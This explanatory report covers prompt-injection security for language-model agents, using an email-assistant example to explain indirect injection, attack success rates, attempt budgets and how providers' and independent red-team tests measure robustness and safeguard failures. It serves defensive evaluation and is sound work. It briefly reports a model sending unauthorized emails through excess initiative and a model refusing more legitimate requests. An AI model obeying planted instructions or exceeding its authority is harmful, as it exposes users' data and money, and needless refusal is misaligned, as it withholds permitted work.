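# Independent Evaluation and Provider Assurances of Security for Language Models in Agents

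## What does security mean for a language model that acts through tools?

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as email, a browser or a shell, so its output can send a message, delete a file or move money. Security for an agent mostly means that no one other than the user can steer those actions and that they stay within what the user authorized.

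Usually one company (the provider) trains a model and offers it to others, and another (the developer) builds an agent on top of it. To learn how well the model resists attack, the developer mostly has to rely on the provider's system card, a published report on the model's tests and safeguards. Readers need to know many technical terms to understand these reports. An email assistant that reads a user's messages, searches the user's files and sends replies can illustrate nearly all of these terms.

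### One request from start to finish

Suppose an office manager tells the assistant to find a roofing supplier's latest invoice, check the amount against the contract on file, and write back to the supplier.

1. The harness, which is the software around the model that feeds it text, runs its tool calls and sets its permissions, puts together the first input. This holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the manager's request.
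2. The model produces a tool call, a request with arguments that the harness carries out as an action. This one names the mailbox search and gives the supplier's name as its argument. Nothing has happened yet in the outside world, because the model has only written some structured text. The harness checks it and runs the search.
3. The search returns a tool result: the full text of the supplier's latest email. The harness adds that text to everything that came before and sends the whole lot back to the model.
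4. Working from the longer input, the model calls the file search, and the contract goes into the input as well.
5. The model calls the send tool with a recipient and a message. The harness carries out the call, and the reply is gone.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes agents by the same loop in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In this loop, software acts on the model's output, then adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model works from.

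The problem starts at step 3, which adds an outsider's words to a sequence that until then came entirely from the developer and the manager. If some of the outsider's words read like instructions, the model may act on them.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. A database engine can keep a query separate from the values that a stranger types into a web form, and programmers who use that feature prevent SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer nothing equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can mark the email as data, and providers can train models to prioritise instructions over anything inside data. Both make attacks less likely to succeed, but neither creates a boundary that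 the software enforces. Based on how current models work, David C judges it quite possible, though not proven, that nobody will ever completely fix the vulnerability.

He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider without the model's privileges can trick it into using them. So for the email assistant, the worst case is about as bad as letting the supplier search the mailbox and files and send emails directly.

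An attack has to succeed at several steps, though. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to attack an assistant much like this one. Participants wrote emails to a simulated mailbox, and an email counted as a success only if the assistant retrieved it, the defences failed to detect it, and the model called the send tool with the right arguments. At the hardest level, the model also had to copy a profit forecast from someone else's email. The 839 participants submitted 208,095 distinct texts, of which about 29,000 triggered the tool and about 3,000 did so undetected.

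### Who is attacking, if anyone

The contest dealt with indirect prompt injection, in which a third party tries to redirect an agent's actions by planting instructions in content the agent reads. For example, the supplier, or a thief with access to the supplier's account, hides a request for bank statements in the invoice email. The manager has done nothing wrong and may never notice. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV because an employer uses a model to score candidates.

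In a direct prompt injection, the hostile text comes from the user. For example, a developer's system prompt might limit the assistant to addresses inside the firm, and an employee might type something that gets the model to ignore that limit. In jailbreaking, the attacker is also the user, but the aim is to make the model produce something its restrictions rule out, such as a convincing fraud letter. NIST classifies both as "direct prompting attacks".

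Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", complained that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. In *Prompt injection*, his collected posts on the subject, Willison (2025) counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. He concedes that the two overlap, since some applications write their safety rules into the system prompt, and a user who overrides those rules has arguably done both.

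The distinction matters when a developer reads a test result or buys a filter. A jailbreak usually aims for output that looks bad no matter who asked for it. An indirect injection can look harmless. A request to forward the latest sales figures is legitimate when it comes from the manager but an attack when it comes from the supplier. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may miss it for this reason. Likewise, a developer can infer very little about what happens at step 3 from a model's record of refusing dangerous questions.

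An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. The manager asks the assistant to sort out the invoice, meaning that it should query the amount, and the assistant writes back accepting the charge. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an industry body of companies that train advanced models, mentions only in passing that an agent may try to fulfil a harmless request in a way the user did not intend. The brief adds that the same layers of control may also help in this case. Injection tests will not reveal the problem, because they measure whether an attacker reached a goal.

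### How a test keeps score

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test bench that later evaluators have often reused. It pairs a user task, such as summarising appointments, with an injection task, such as sending a security code to an outsider. Its office environment, with email, calendar and file storage, has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 pairs. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the attack text goes where a stranger's text would naturally appear, inside an email body or a file. Afterwards, ordinary code checks the mailbox to see whether the message was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge because a good injection might fool it too.

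The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. If the security code leaks in 12 of the 240 pairs, the rate is 5% of scenarios. The rate depends heavily on which unit is counted. In the contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, about 1.4% of distinct texts fully succeeded. That doesn't make the assistant 98.6% safe, because the total includes many weak attempts, which participants could make without penalty, and one working email is enough to lose the data.

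The attempt budget, k, is the number of tries an attacker is allowed against one scenario. If every try had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 2% chance per try would become about 64% at k = 50. Real attacks don't always fit this formula. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of five injection tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one try and 80% with 25. With p = 57%, the formula gives almost 100% for 25 tries. The measured rate is probably lower because the tasks vary widely, with some succeeding almost every time and others hardly ever. A developer therefore can't calculate the rate at k = 25 from a published rate at k = 1, and someone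 has to measure it by running the extra tries.

A static attack is a text that the attacker writes beforehand and does not change in response to the target, as when the supplier pastes a known trick into the invoice. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text based on how the target or its defences respond. The supplier sends a version, sees that nothing came back, and rewrites it. CAISI compared ready-made and newly developed attacks on an agent running the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest ready-made attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red-teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it) then developed new attacks against that model on some of the office tasks and tried them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The model is long out of date, so neither figure describes anything on sale now, but the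 gap is a reason to check which kind of attack was used whenever a reported success rate is low.

It can be hard to say whether an attack is adaptive. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes count a pair as broken if any attack in a fixed collection works, and they describe this as a model of an adaptive attacker. It is closer to a static attacker with more attempts, since nobody rewrites the attacks. The contest emails were adaptive when they were written, because their writers knew which defences they faced and got feedback on each submission. They became static when Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed them against other models. They still worked 47% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model specially trained to resist injection, against which attacks had succeeded less than 5% of the time on earlier benchmarks. An attacker who could revise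 the emails for those models would presumably do better.

A surface is the setting in which an agent encounters attacks: tool use, coding, computer use or browsing. The email assistant works on the tool-use surface, where each call specifies an operation and its arguments. If it operated the manager's webmail by moving a mouse and reading the screen, it would be on the computer-use surface, and hostile text could reach it through anything on the screen. Attacks that work on one surface sometimes work on another. The replayed contest emails, for instance, succeeded 37% of the time against a simple coding agent.

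The last measure is utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes. A filter that blocks every email with an attachment would stop both the supplier's attack and the invoice. AgentDojo reports utility with and without attacks, and an attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing utility. Some of the weaker models of 2024 looked fairly secure because, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out, they often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked.

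### Who controls what

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) represents an agent as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. The paper argues that a test result applies to S as a whole, because changing the commands the harness exposes can alter the outcome even if the model's weights stay the same.

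The provider controls M. It sets the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and it can train the assistant to be less likely to act on planted text. A developer who rents the model has no say in the weights or the training but controls H, which determines what tools exist, which folders the file search can reach, and whether a reply is sent immediately or waits for the manager's approval. Any such check or limit that sits outside the weights and can stop an input or an action is an external guardrail. Neither company controls who writes to the mailbox. The figures in a system card come from a configuration that the provider chose, which did not include the roofing supplier.

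In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a responsibility shared by five kinds of actor. Its list uses "developers" to mean the companies responsible for the underlying models, that is, the providers, although a sentence just above the list also applies the word to whoever builds the agent. The Forum expects these companies to anticipate how others will deploy their models, assess general risks and keep working on defences against injection. The company behind the email assistant is mostly a "deployer". Deployers can isolate the agent from other systems, grant it the least access it needs, validate inputs and outputs, watch for odd behaviour and keep logs. Tooling and harness providers supply parts that others build in. Third parties, such as merchants and website hosts, may be able to detect how much authority an agent has. Users decide what to entrust to the agent, and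 the Forum notes that the possible damage grows with the permissions they grant.

This split is a sensible description of who can do what, but an association of providers drew it up, and it has a gap. None of the five entries makes anyone responsible for attacking the finished agent, with its actual tools and permissions, before it goes into use. The provider has tested the model in a harness it chose, while the developer uses a different harness and very often has only the provider's assurances about the model.

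A developer in that position must decide how far to rely on the provider's statements about security, what an independent evaluation must contain before its result is useful for judging an agent like this one, and when to put guardrails around the model whatever the tests show. An evaluation is independent if the provider does not control its design, conduct or publication.

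## What do model providers say about their own security tests?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, calls the model "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This summary page doesn't state the attack success rate, the attacker used or the number of attempts allowed, and it refers readers to the full system card. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported a 2.0% chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts, on a benchmark of 28 scenarios.

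Anthropic's statement gives a measured result, so a developer can ask where the attacks came from, look up other models on the same benchmark, and check whether the next model does better. OpenAI's statement is a general assurance that may well rest on careful measurement, but a reader of that page alone can't tell whether the attack success rate fell from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 0.1%. Providers can also say nothing about a surface or a kind of attack, which readers easily overlook because there is no claim to question.

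### How providers attack their own models

Much of the testing is automated. Anthropic uses Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan whose agents combine search, reinforcement learning and insights from human attackers to get steadily better at exploiting a model's weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the standard version of Shade found no successful attacks against the company's latest models in coding. Anthropic and Gray Swan therefore trained a stronger attacker against older models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. For an earlier test of its Chrome extension, Anthropic used its own attacker, which tried and combined injection techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts per environment. OpenAI also has in-house automated attackers, but in its overview of Astra it mentions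 them only as a check on jailbreaks.

The remaining attacks come from people. For its browser test, Anthropic worked with professional red-teamers who looked for new attacks in complex web environments. The company kept 129 of these environments out of its models' training, and a program in each one checks whether the injection succeeded.

Gray Swan also runs public contests and turns the results into benchmarks. Participants attack a range of models, and Gray Swan collects the attacks that work against many of them into a fixed set that can be replayed against new models. The older benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), covers 19 tool-use scenarios. Its successor, Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI), has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios across tool use, coding and computer use. The UK AI Security Institute collaborated on both, and CAISI and several model companies also collaborated on the second.

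In a live bug bounty, people compete for prizes by attacking the new model itself. Gray Swan hosted a week-long bounty for Anthropic that included Opus 4.8. It had 12 scenarios, four each for tool use, coding and browsing. The red-teamers didn't know which model they were attacking, and each could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model. By Anthropic's account, Opus 4.8 ranked between its predecessor Opus 4.7 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and ahead of comparable models from other companies. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card, so the results in the card come from automated attackers and attacks that people had written earlier.

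Outsiders take part in all of this, but the provider chooses them. An earlier comparison by VentureBeat, a technology news site, listed Gray Swan, the UK institute and Apollo as Anthropic's outside red-teamers, more than 400 external testers for OpenAI, and four organisations for Google. These lists cover red-teaming of every kind, so even a long list doesn't mean that anyone on it tried to hijack an agent.

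### The published results

The rows for Anthropic's and Google's newest models are based on short summaries. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), calls the model "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report, gives Google's result for its new model as 0.7% of cases but doesn't describe the test.

In the table, a slash separates results with safeguards off from results with safeguards on, and a semicolon separates the rate over attempts from the rate over scenarios. "Not given" means that the information is missing from the summary or news report, though a full system card may include it. All the measured Claude results come from tests with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

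| Model | Surface | Attacker | Attempt budget per scenario | Safeguards | Unit counted | Result | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Tool use (ART) | Contest attacks, replayed | 100 | Not specified | Chance of at least one success | 9.6% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Shade, trained on older models | 200 | Off / on | Attempts; scenarios (40) | 7.03% / 2.09%; 57.5% / 37.5% | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's tool |
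| Claude Opus 4.8 | Computer use | Shade | 200 | Off / on | Attempts; scenarios (14) | 7.14% / 5.11%; 50.0% / 57.1% | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's tool |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browsing | Professional red-teamers' attacks on Opus 4.7, replayed | 10 | Off / on | Attempts; scenarios (129) | 31.5% / 0.5%; 62.8% / 3.9% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Tool use, coding, computer use (IPI) | Contest attacks, replayed | 15 | Off | Chance of at least one success | 2.0% | Anthropic, on a shared benchmark |
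| Claude Opus 5 | Coding | Shade, trained on older models | 200 | Off / on | Attempts; scenarios (40) | 0.56% / 0.18%; 32.5% / 10% | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's tool |
| Claude Opus 5 | Computer use | Shade | 200 | Off / on | Attempts; scenarios (14) | 0.54% / 0.25%; 7.1% / 7.1% | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's tool |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing | Professional red-teamers' attacks | 10 | Off / on | Attempts; scenarios (129) | 3.70% / 0%; 8.5% / 0% | Anthropic |
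| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | "More resistant than Opus 5" | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Tool use, coding, computer use (IPI) | Contest attacks, replayed | 15 | Unknown (public service) | Chance of at least one success | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | "Significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
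| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | "Cases" | 0.7% | Google |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Tool use, coding, computer use (IPI) | Contest attacks, replayed | 15 | Unknown (public service) | Chance of at least one success | 16.5% | Anthropic |

Most of the results in the table are Anthropic's because it publishes the most detail. A provider that reports a high figure, such as 31.5%, gives developers more information than one that reports nothing, and the figure is not evidence that its model is worse than those without published results.

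The gap between the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios broken is widest when the attacker gets many tries. In coding tests of Opus 5 without safeguards, about 45 of 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded, and they broke 13 of the 40 scenarios (about 33%). If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, 200 tries per scenario would have broken about 67% of them. The actual share was about half that because the successes clustered in certain scenarios.

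Successful attacks clustered even more in computer use, where every success against Opus 5 fell in one of 14 scenarios. The average success rate was 0.54%, but about one in 13 attempts succeeded in that scenario, while all 200 attempts failed in each of the others. In the browser tests without safeguards, about 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded, all in 11 environments, and attacks that worked at all did so more than four times in ten. An attacker who has found one of those weak spots therefore has much better odds than the overall rate of 3.70%.

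Safeguards brought the browser figure for Opus 5 down to zero, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Anthropic used a setting called auto mode, in which detectors called probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it, and a separate classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, although the article limits the claim to Anthropic's own software. The result is strong, but if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3% (the 95% upper confidence bound). They aren't a random sample, so that bound is only a guide.

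Safeguards helped much less in computer use. When Anthropic switched them on for Opus 4.8, the share of broken scenarios rose slightly, from 50.0% to 57.1%. The increase comes from one additional scenario, in which a single attempt out of 200 succeeded, and Anthropic reasonably treats it as noise. Still, the test found no measurable benefit from the safeguards across 200 attempts.

Anthropic does not report utility in the prompt injection sections of these two cards. It writes that Opus 4.8 offers "a better trade-off between robustness and false positives" than Opus 4.7, which was harder to attack in coding. But it gives no false-positive rate, so this claim is a general assurance even though it appears among measurements.

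### Which figures cannot be compared

The two Anthropic cards give different results for Opus 4.8 with safeguards. In the May card, browser attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts and 3.9% of scenarios. In the July card, they succeeded in 0.08% of attempts, or one in 1,290. The results without safeguards are identical in both cards, so apparently the attacks were the same and the safeguards had changed. The May figure is for the safeguards Anthropic had deployed at the time, while the July figure is for auto mode, which Anthropic calls its strongest set of safeguards. Anyone who compares the May figure for Opus 4.8 with the July figure for Opus 5 will therefore credit the new model with an improvement that came mostly from the safeguards.

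Comparisons between models can also be misleading when the attacks were developed against only some of them. The red-teamers developed their browser attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them against other models. The attacks succeeded in 40.0% of attempts against Opus 4.7 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. In coding and computer use, where nobody had tuned the attacks to Opus 4.7 in particular, attacks succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 than against Opus 4.7. Anthropic also warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the other models on the IPI benchmark, because contestants had attacked that model directly when they produced the attacks.

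This also affects the meaning of "adaptive", a word Anthropic uses for all its coding, computer-use and browser tests. The browser attacks had become close to static by the time they were used on Opus 4.8, like the contest emails that Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed. The coding attacker falls between static and adaptive. Anthropic trained it on earlier models and gave it 200 attempts per scenario against the new one. In May the company said the attacker could use these attempts to refine its attack. But the May card gives 7.03% as the success rate for one attempt against Opus 4.8, and the same figure appears in July as the share of all attempts that succeeded. The two rates would normally differ if the attacker had improved much over its attempts.

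Anthropic's July card compares its models with those of its competitors. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher rate than for 15 attempts against Opus 5. Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may or may not have had some. If anything, that difference should have favoured the others. Other model companies also helped create the benchmark, which makes it less likely to favour Anthropic. Still, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and chose to publish it, and the contest attacks are fixed texts that weren't adapted to either model. The large gap between Sol and Opus 5 is probably real for attacks of this kind, but the factor of ten may not hold for other kinds.

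A single ranking of models would be misleading because the order changes with the surface being attacked. Attacks on Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded in only 0.45% of attempts in coding without safeguards but 29.7% in the browser. Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate in the browser, at 0.93%, but about four times as many computer-use attempts succeeded against it as against Opus 5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Haiku 5.5. It largely matches Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but does worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, mostly because of graphical computer use.

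Extended thinking lowered the share of injection attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 in coding tests, from 17.44% to 7.03%, but raised it in browser tests, from 17.8% to 31.5%. Because the results vary with the test and the settings, a developer who looks up the injection rate for Opus 4.8 will find at least a dozen figures.

### What OpenAI, Google and Meta have disclosed

When Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's newest model, VentureBeat compared what the four companies had published about prompt injection. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had published one narrow internal test, on connectors (links between the model and outside services such as email). The test used known attacks, and OpenAI gave a single score without saying how it changed as attempts increased.

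OpenAI's overview of Astra supports some claims in much more detail than others. For misaligned behaviour, OpenAI cites a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many serious flags as Sol. For jailbreaks, it describes the kinds of internal and external testing, including a check that attacks from earlier rounds no longer work. For prompt injection, it offers only one sentence, which calls Astra "more robust than Sol". That comparison is hard to interpret without a baseline figure for Sol, and the only one in the table is Anthropic's 20.0%.

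Anthropic's launch posts are no more informative than OpenAI's summary, and the one for Opus 5.5 slightly overstates the evidence. It calls the model more resistant than Opus 5, but the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says only that the model did "similarly or better" on every injection test reported. That summary also includes a warning, which the launch post does not mention, that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

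Google has been inconsistent about publishing its security tests. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) announced a white paper on how the company had made Gemini 2.5 its "most secure model family to date". The paper described a range of systematic attacks on Gemini 2.0 and explained how Google had used the results in developing the next version. For the Gemini 3 series, VentureBeat found a model card and a separate report on severe risks, but no published injection test on any surface. Google may have tested those models thoroughly, but nobody outside the company could have known the results.

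Google has become much more forthcoming with Argon. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards that act while the model runs, monitoring after launch, and outside safety testing. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi counts 217 pages in the report and calls the model's resistance to prompt injection "world class". But thezvi also found the report frustrating because many scores were impossible to interpret, and complains that Google switched between two older Gemini models in its comparisons so that Argon always scored better.

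Punto Informatico quotes a figure of 0.7% but doesn't make clear whether this is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded after hundreds of attempts, so it can't be ranked against the other figures in the table. If it is the share of attempts, it is in the same range as the 0.56% for Opus 5 in coding, where attacks eventually succeeded in a third of the scenarios. The same figure as a share of scenarios would be a far better result.

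Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* lists the protections for users of its Gemini agent, which include isolated computing environments, classifiers that scan incoming content, rules on outgoing links, checks on commands, and user confirmation before high-impact actions. The list is valuable to anyone who designs an agent, but a developer needs a test to know how often these protections fail. Google writes that "no detector catches every injection attempt" and gives this as its reason for adding fixed rules outside the model.

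Meta is harder to compare with other providers because it releases the weights of many of its models and leaves much of the protection to whoever runs them. VentureBeat found no card for a closed Meta model. VentureBeat listed Meta's open protection tools, called Purple Llama, and one injection test, which used the 97 tasks of AgentDojo without repeated attempts. AgentDojo results for a protection tool wouldn't transfer to Muse Spark, a newer Meta model. The 16.5% in the table for Muse Spark comes from Anthropic.

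Some of the providers' general statements acknowledge the limits of their defenses. Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. When Anthropic launched its Chrome extension with Opus 4.5, it wrote that an attack success rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune. These concessions deserve more weight than the providers' reassurances because the companies had a commercial reason not to make them.

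### The case for testing in-house

Providers' own figures can be useful because providers can test a model before anyone else has it, while they can still change it. Google used its attacks on one generation of Gemini to train the next, and OpenAI describes a cycle of jailbreak testing and repair before Astra's release. An outsider who starts on launch day can only report on a finished product that developers have already begun to build on.

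A provider can also test a model separately from its safeguards. Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, always runs with probes, which are small detectors trained on the model's internal representations. Outsiders normally can't see those representations, and if they attacked Cowork they would see only the combined effect of the model and its safeguards. Anthropic switched the safeguards off for its test and found that attacks on Opus 5 alone succeeded in 3.70% of browser attempts. Without that figure, nobody would know how much auto mode contributed to the zero success rate, which matters to developers whose own harness lacks it.

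Providers can also run larger tests than most outside testers. The coding table in the Opus 5 card covers 14 combinations of model and settings across four models, with 8,000 attempts each, for a total of 112,000 attempts on one surface. Few outside testers could pay for this at ordinary prices, and a provider might block an account that tried. The provider can repeat the same test on every new model. It can also keep its test environments out of the training data, though outsiders have to take this on trust.

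Model providers sometimes publish unfavorable results from their own security tests. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was easier to hijack than Opus 4.7 in several settings, and that without safeguards, Opus 5 did worse in the browser than the smaller Sonnet 5.

The weak point is that the provider decides which tests to run, which to publish, and when to replace them. Anthropic had a good reason to drop ART from the Opus 5 card, since its models had nearly saturated the benchmark. It also warned in May that its coding results weren't comparable with earlier cards because it had trained a new attacker. These changes probably improved the tests, but they leave customers with very few figures measured the same way across more than two or three models, and no way to check whether tests that were dropped or never published would have shown worse results.

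## How much does a provider's figure say about a developer's own agent?

Suppose the company behind the email assistant reads that attacks on its chosen model succeed 2% of the time. Even if the provider measured this accurately, attacks on the assistant could succeed 20% of the time, or almost never, because the assistant may share nothing with the provider's test except the model.

### The same model on different surfaces

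Figures for a single model can differ widely between tasks, as in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. No attack succeeded in any coding setting, even with 200 attempts per scenario and no safeguards. In computer use, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 57.1% of scenarios with safeguards on.

The results below are for extended thinking, except that Anthropic reported browsing with safeguards only for the standard mode.

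| Surface (Opus 4.6) | Attempt budget per scenario | Success within the budget, safeguards off | Success within the budget, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.06% | 0.77% |
| Tool use (ART) | 100 | 21.7% (safeguards not specified) | Not given |
| Computer use | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

If the email assistant worked by clicking through the manager's webmail, the closest match would be the computer-use result, which is the worst of the four. A developer who saw only the coding result might conclude that Opus 4.6 had solved prompt injection.

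The attacker changed along with the environment, so VentureBeat was not quite right to describe the contrast as the result of moving "that same attack" from a coding environment to a graphical one. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had already reached 0% on the older computer-use test with extended thinking, so Anthropic got a stronger attacker from Gray Swan. Against the older attacker, Opus 4.6 also stayed at 0% with extended thinking, and was at 7.14% without it. The coding result depended on the attacker too. When Anthropic and Gray Swan later trained a stronger one for coding, it succeeded in more than half the scenarios against Opus 4.8.

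So nobody can tell from these tests how much of the gap comes from the surface and how much from the attacker. Either way, a developer can't use a figure for coding in place of a missing figure for computer use.

A fix that works in one setting may not work in another. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes took too much initiative, and in rare cases sent unauthorized emails to finish a task. Better instructions reduced some of this behaviour in coding, and Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, accordingly. But instructions made no difference when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

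### Safeguards that run only in the product

Most developers use a model through an API, which lets their software send text to the model and receive its output. The provider's own products often add safeguards to the same model. Anthropic's result of zero successful browser attacks on Opus 5, for example, depended on auto mode. For a developer whose harness has nothing like it, the more relevant starting point is the result without safeguards, where attacks succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios.

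Some of these layers are specific to one product. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic built a detector and an improved system prompt for its Chrome extension. It has described later safeguards more broadly, but still in terms of its products. In July 2026, it wrote that it runs injection probes "across many of our products", but it did not promise the same for agents that others build. Unless the provider confirms that the same probes inspect API traffic, a developer should assume that they don't.

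OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, similarly separates measures in the model, such as training against prompt injection, from measures in the product, such as a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) and configurable network access. A developer who puts a model like this into a different harness keeps the effects of the training but has to supply the sandbox and the network limits.

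The best figures on the difference between product and API are about harmful requests from users, which is a different problem from injection. For Opus 5, Anthropic compared the API without a system prompt with claude.ai, its consumer chat service. On single harmful requests, the model gave harmless responses 96.34% of the time on the API and 98.54% on claude.ai, so harmful responses were about two and a half times as common on the API.

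The gap was wider in some long conversations. In those about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately throughout in 69% of cases on the API and 90% on claude.ai, each with a margin of error of nine points. For child safety, the figures were 86% and 99%. For election integrity, both figures were 91%.

Anthropic credits its system prompt for the improvement, but the claude.ai tests also always used extended thinking, while the API figures average runs with and without it. Both tests left out the real-time probes and later monitoring that Anthropic uses in production, so the full difference between the product and the bare API may be larger.

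Based on these results, Anthropic encourages API developers to add safeguards comparable to its own system prompt if their users may include minors or bad actors. It recommends "comparable safeguards and robust mitigations" where users may be in distress. Help Net Security reports similar advice for Haiku 5.5, which got worse at handling long conversations about weapons when Anthropic tested it through the API without a system prompt.

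This is sensible advice for a public chatbot. But the developer of the email assistant could follow all of it and be no safer from the roofing supplier, because the manager's request is harmless and the danger comes from the email.

### The developer's own instructions

Most developers write their own system prompt, which puts their agent in a configuration that the provider has never tested. The prompt can have a large effect on the agent's security.

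Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with 49 malicious requests, such as requests to help create malware, and ran each one ten times. The model refused 83.20% of the time. Anthropic then added instructions to the system prompt and attached a reminder to every file the model read, telling it to consider whether the file was malicious. The refusal rate rose to 99.59%, so the number of runs without a refusal fell from about 82 to two. The model also completed more of the legitimate security tasks, 95.59% instead of 91.75%.

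These instructions affected refusal rates more than the choice of model did. The four models compared refused between 63.06% and 83.20% of the time without the instructions, and even the weakest refused 95.10% of the time with them. A developer who picks a model by its published refusal rate but omits the instructions used to produce that rate may do worse than one who picks a weaker model and keeps them.

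The test shows that a figure measured with the provider's prompt depends partly on that prompt. It doesn't show that a reminder on incoming emails would stop injections equally well, because the test again involved malicious users.

### Tools and permissions

On the IPI benchmark, an attack on Opus 5 counts as successful if it causes an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking private data, deleting data or spending money. Even with the same model, which of these actions the email assistant can take depends on its tools. If the manager must approve every outgoing message, a hijacked model can't send the bank statements without that approval. If the developer adds a payment tool, the supplier has a new target that no published test covered.

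An attack success rate also doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack does. A developer might accept a 2% chance of a wrong calendar entry but not a 2% chance of an emptied account.

Anthropic argues that its tests give the attacker unrealistic advantages. The test attacker can optimize directly against the scenarios and gets many attempts, while a real attacker typically doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every try. Anthropic also selected its browser environments so that the model always saw the planted text, whereas a real agent may never open the page that contains it. The attack success rate in actual use could therefore be lower than the published one.

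The argument is strongest for a custom agent inside one firm, with someone watching the logs. It is weaker for a popular product, because an attacker can open an account and practise on their own copy until something works. The argument also assumes that someone notices failed attempts. An assistant that ignores 50 hostile emails without reporting them lets the sender try 50 times undetected.

### After the next update

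Between November 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic released six versions of Opus (4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5). OpenAI is moving about as quickly. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the card for a successor to GPT-6 Astra less than three months after Astra's release. By the time a developer has finished building on a model, its security figures may describe a version the provider no longer recommends.

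A newer version isn't always safer in every respect. Opus 5.5 did at least about as well as Opus 5 on all of Anthropic's injection tests, but it had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models compared in Anthropic's agent tests. Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic also found that it refused more legitimate requests and was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts.

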